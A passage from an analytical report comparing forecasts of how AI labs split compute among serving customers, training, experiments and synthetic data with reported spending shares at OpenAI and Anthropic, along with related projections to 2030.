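The share therefore depends heavily on what fraction of tokens the filter keeps. To get the same training data, OpenAI would need about 11 percent of its compute if it kept one token in eight, and about 38 percent if it kept one in 32. Dean offers no direct evidence for the ratio of 16 to 1 or for the 500 trillion tokens. For comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated at most about 0.2 trillion tokens.

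The forecast also implies that OpenAI's models generated more text for training than for customers in 2024. Dean estimates that they processed about 2 trillion tokens a day for customers, half of them input, so they generated roughly 365 trillion tokens for customers over the year, compared with 505 trillion for training data.

### Why steady shares assume a near-offset

Dean's estimate for serving in 2024 already includes longer thinking. Dean starts from Sam Altman's statement in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day, and assumes that output had grown to 400 billion tokens a day by mid-year and that the release of o1 and its variants then quadrupled it to 1.6 trillion.

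From 2024 to 2026, the company's total compute grows 16-fold. Serving grows nearly 14-fold, from 82,500 chips to 1.12 million, while all other uses, including research and training, together grow about 17-fold, so serving's share of the total falls slightly.

Synthetic data grows 16-fold in this period, as fast as the total, so its share stays the same. As in the worked budget, serving can keep roughly the same share without a surge in data generation if the other uses grow too. Post-training and experiments each grow 24-fold, which more than makes up for slower growth in pre-training.

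If data generation includes rollouts, as it does in the worked budget, its share of compute rises from 31 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2026. Over the same period, pre-training's share falls by eight percentage points and serving's by five.

Dean expects serving's share of compute to stay about the same through 2025 and then decline as internal work becomes more important, but doesn't argue that longer thinking and data generation should balance. A moderate error in estimating demand for thinking would change the result. If serving in 2026 needed twice as much compute as Dean allowed, and the other uses stayed the same, its share would be 44 percent instead of 28.

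### Why serving's share falls in 2027

Between 2026 and late 2027, serving's share of compute falls by 15 percentage points and the share for training runs falls by 20. Experiments gain 29 of these 35 points, and synthetic data gains only two.

This happens because, in the scenario, AI models take over most of AI researchers' work during 2027. Running these models takes only 6 percent of the company's compute, but they produce far more ideas than the company can test, so compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Dean also expects the company to delay releasing its best models because they are so useful inside the lab.

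Data generation matters more at the start of this change. Its share rises by seven points between 2026 and early 2027, while serving's falls by eight. Data generation's share then falls by five points while serving's falls by another seven, so data generation can't explain the decline in serving's share over the whole year.

In this forecast, compute for serving customers still grows, from 1.12 million chips in 2026 to nearly 2 million in late 2027, but compute for experiments grows faster, from 240,000 chips to more than 5 million. Serving's falling share is a sign of automated research, not evidence that data generation has overtaken longer thinking.

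### The forecast and the reported spending

Dean's forecast has been accurate about total compute so far. Epoch AI's year-end estimates for OpenAI imply averages of about 245,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 1.06 million for 2025, while Dean forecast 250,000 and 1 million. Dean expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

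The forecast did much worse on serving's share.

| | Dean's leading lab | OpenAI's spending | Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33% | 26% | no figure |
| 2025 | 30% | 45–50% | 40% |
| 2026 | 28% | no figure | 27% (first half) |

Dean expected serving's share to fall slightly, but OpenAI's 2025 figure shows a rise of about 20 points. Differences in what counts as serving can't explain a gap that large. A lab's accounts may include monitoring in the cost of serving, but that would add only two points to the forecast.

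The forecast was also close on revenue, with $14 billion for 2025 against an actual $13 billion. Its main error was therefore in how much computing OpenAI would use per dollar of revenue, and longer thinking probably explains only part of that error.

Anthropic's 27 percent is almost exactly what Dean forecast for 2026. But Anthropic's figure fell from 44 percent in a year, whereas Dean forecast a slow decline from 33 percent, so the match gives little support to the reasoning behind the forecast.

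Dean and Epoch AI disagree about experiments mostly because they categorize compute differently. Dean assigns experiments only 4 percent of all compute in 2024, far less than Epoch AI does, but Dean's "training runs" category, at 40 percent, includes much more than the final runs of released models.

Dean justifies the 40 percent with a four-month pre-training run on 100,000 H100s and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number of chips. Together these take about 22 percent of the year's chip time, and Dean names no use for the other 18 percentage points. The pre-training run alone takes 13 percent. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $580 million, close to outside estimates of about $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs that year.

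Suppose we count only that pre-training run as a final run and the other 27 points of training as research. Research, which also includes synthetic data, experiments and staff use, then takes 52 percent of compute in Dean's forecast. The comparable figure from OpenAI's reported spending is 66 percent. Dean's higher estimate for serving accounts for half of the remaining gap.

Dean forecasts that experiments will rise from 4 to 35 percent of compute as AI takes over research. A lab that reported 35 percent today might only be using a broader definition of experiments, which makes the forecast harder to use as a warning sign.

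The forecast has the leading company finish a final training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, at least 40 times less, though some labs may have trained much larger models. Labs got about as many chips as Dean expected, but Anthropic, at least, used a far smaller share of its chips for each final run than forecast.

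### A constant split for ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, assuming the split between training and inference stays the same. They also assume that AI companies use the extra compute to run more copies of their models rather than to let each copy think longer. If each copy thinks twice as long about every task, the same compute supports half as many tasks. They acknowledge that a company could choose longer thinking instead, but expect it to do so only where that is more productive.

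In MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, training and inference currently grow at different rates. The largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year, nearly twice as fast as the stock of chips. This has been possible because each run uses so little of the world's capacity, about 2.5 percent according to Epoch AI. If both rates continued, a single run would need 37 percent of all chips after four years and more than all of them after six. Their moderate scenario for the next decade therefore assumes that the growth of training runs slows to 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as inference, so that each grows about 10,000-fold in ten years.

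Over ten years, a change in the split has little effect on the annual growth rate of inference compute. If inference's share fell from half of all compute to a quarter, inference compute would grow about 5,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold, or 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The share can change only within limits, while the number of chips can keep multiplying. Assuming a constant split is therefore much safer for a ten-year growth rate than for a forecast of next year.

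The estimate also covers the whole world, and individual labs have grown much faster. If OpenAI split its chips the same way it split its spending, its serving compute grew about eightfold in 2025.

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projects that frontier labs will increase both training and inference compute four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The largest training runs would then reach 10^29 FLOP. An earlier Epoch AI study of power, chips and other constraints found that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then.

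This forecast also assumes that growth on one side is offset by equal growth on the other, which keeps the split constant. Besides the argument that developers can trade training compute for inference compute, Epoch AI relies on reported figures for large AI developers, in which inference took 60 to 80 percent of spending or energy. OpenAI's inference share in 2024 was 26 percent, far below that range.

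Epoch AI's main reason to expect a different split is that labs might no longer be able to trade training compute for inference compute. A power shortage could cause this, because a large training run needs a great deal of electricity at a few sites, while a lab can serve customers from many smaller ones. Labs that couldn't get enough power in one place would use more of their compute for inference. Epoch AI doesn't expect power limits to stop training from growing before 2030.

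The projection for training looks demanding given the size of recent models. A lab whose largest run was 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would have to increase that 5.6-fold every year to reach 10^29 by the end of 2030, though labs with larger models would need slower growth.

Both kinds of compute can grow this fast only while the leading labs take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the world total had tripled that year. If their compute started at 20 percent of the total and grew 4.5-fold a year while the total kept tripling, they would need every AI chip in the world after about four years.

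Growth would have to slow well before that, unless chip production sped up enormously. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to sustain fourfold growth after the labs run out of other companies' chips. Without such growth, labs would increasingly have to take compute from research and training to give customers more.

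### Why industry-wide shares are a poor guide

Market researchers' forecasts for the whole industry differ widely. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) estimates that inference overtook training in 2025, with 58.6 percent of spending, up from 26.1 percent in 2022. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) forecasts that inference won't overtake training until 2033.

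The eight-year gap exists partly because the forecasts measure different things. Futurum Group counts revenue from managed services, a market of about $39 billion in 2025. ABI Research counts the power capacity that cloud companies' external customers use. Neither forecast shows how a lab divides its own chips, and a lab's rollouts could appear under either heading.

Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Many of these users do little training of large models.

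The industry's split can therefore change even if no company changes its own. Suppose the leading labs have 40 percent of the world's compute and use half of it for inference, while everyone else uses 80 percent of theirs for inference. Inference then takes 68 percent of the world's compute. If the labs' share of that compute rises to 60 percent and every company keeps the same split, inference falls to 62 percent.

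### What changes if the split moves

How a lab splits its compute affects both how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run for customers. A hypothetical lab has 1 million H100 equivalents, slightly fewer than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Its largest training run uses a fifth of its research and training compute for six months, at 30 percent utilisation. It serves a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10 percent utilisation, so each chip produces 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

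| Serving share | Largest training run | Copies running for customers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 million |
| 50% | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 million |
| 70% | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 million |

From the first row to the last, the training run shrinks by more than half and the number of copies grows by a factor of 2.3. For a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 2.3 is about seven months of growth. An error of this size could change which lab has the largest model in a given year, but it would shift the forecast date for some lab to train a model of a certain size by only about half a year.

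The number of copies also depends on how fast they run. In Dean's example, 1,000 powerful inference chips of a kind the leading company might have in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast copies are 30 times as quick, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens.

The length of a chain of thought can matter more than either choice. A copy of the model that writes 50 tokens a second finishes 36 tasks an hour if each takes 5,000 tokens, but fewer than four if each takes 50,000. If the lab in the table used 50 percent of its chips to serve customers, it could complete 180 million of the shorter tasks an hour or 18 million of the longer ones. Even if it used every chip for serving, it could complete only 36 million of the longer tasks an hour.
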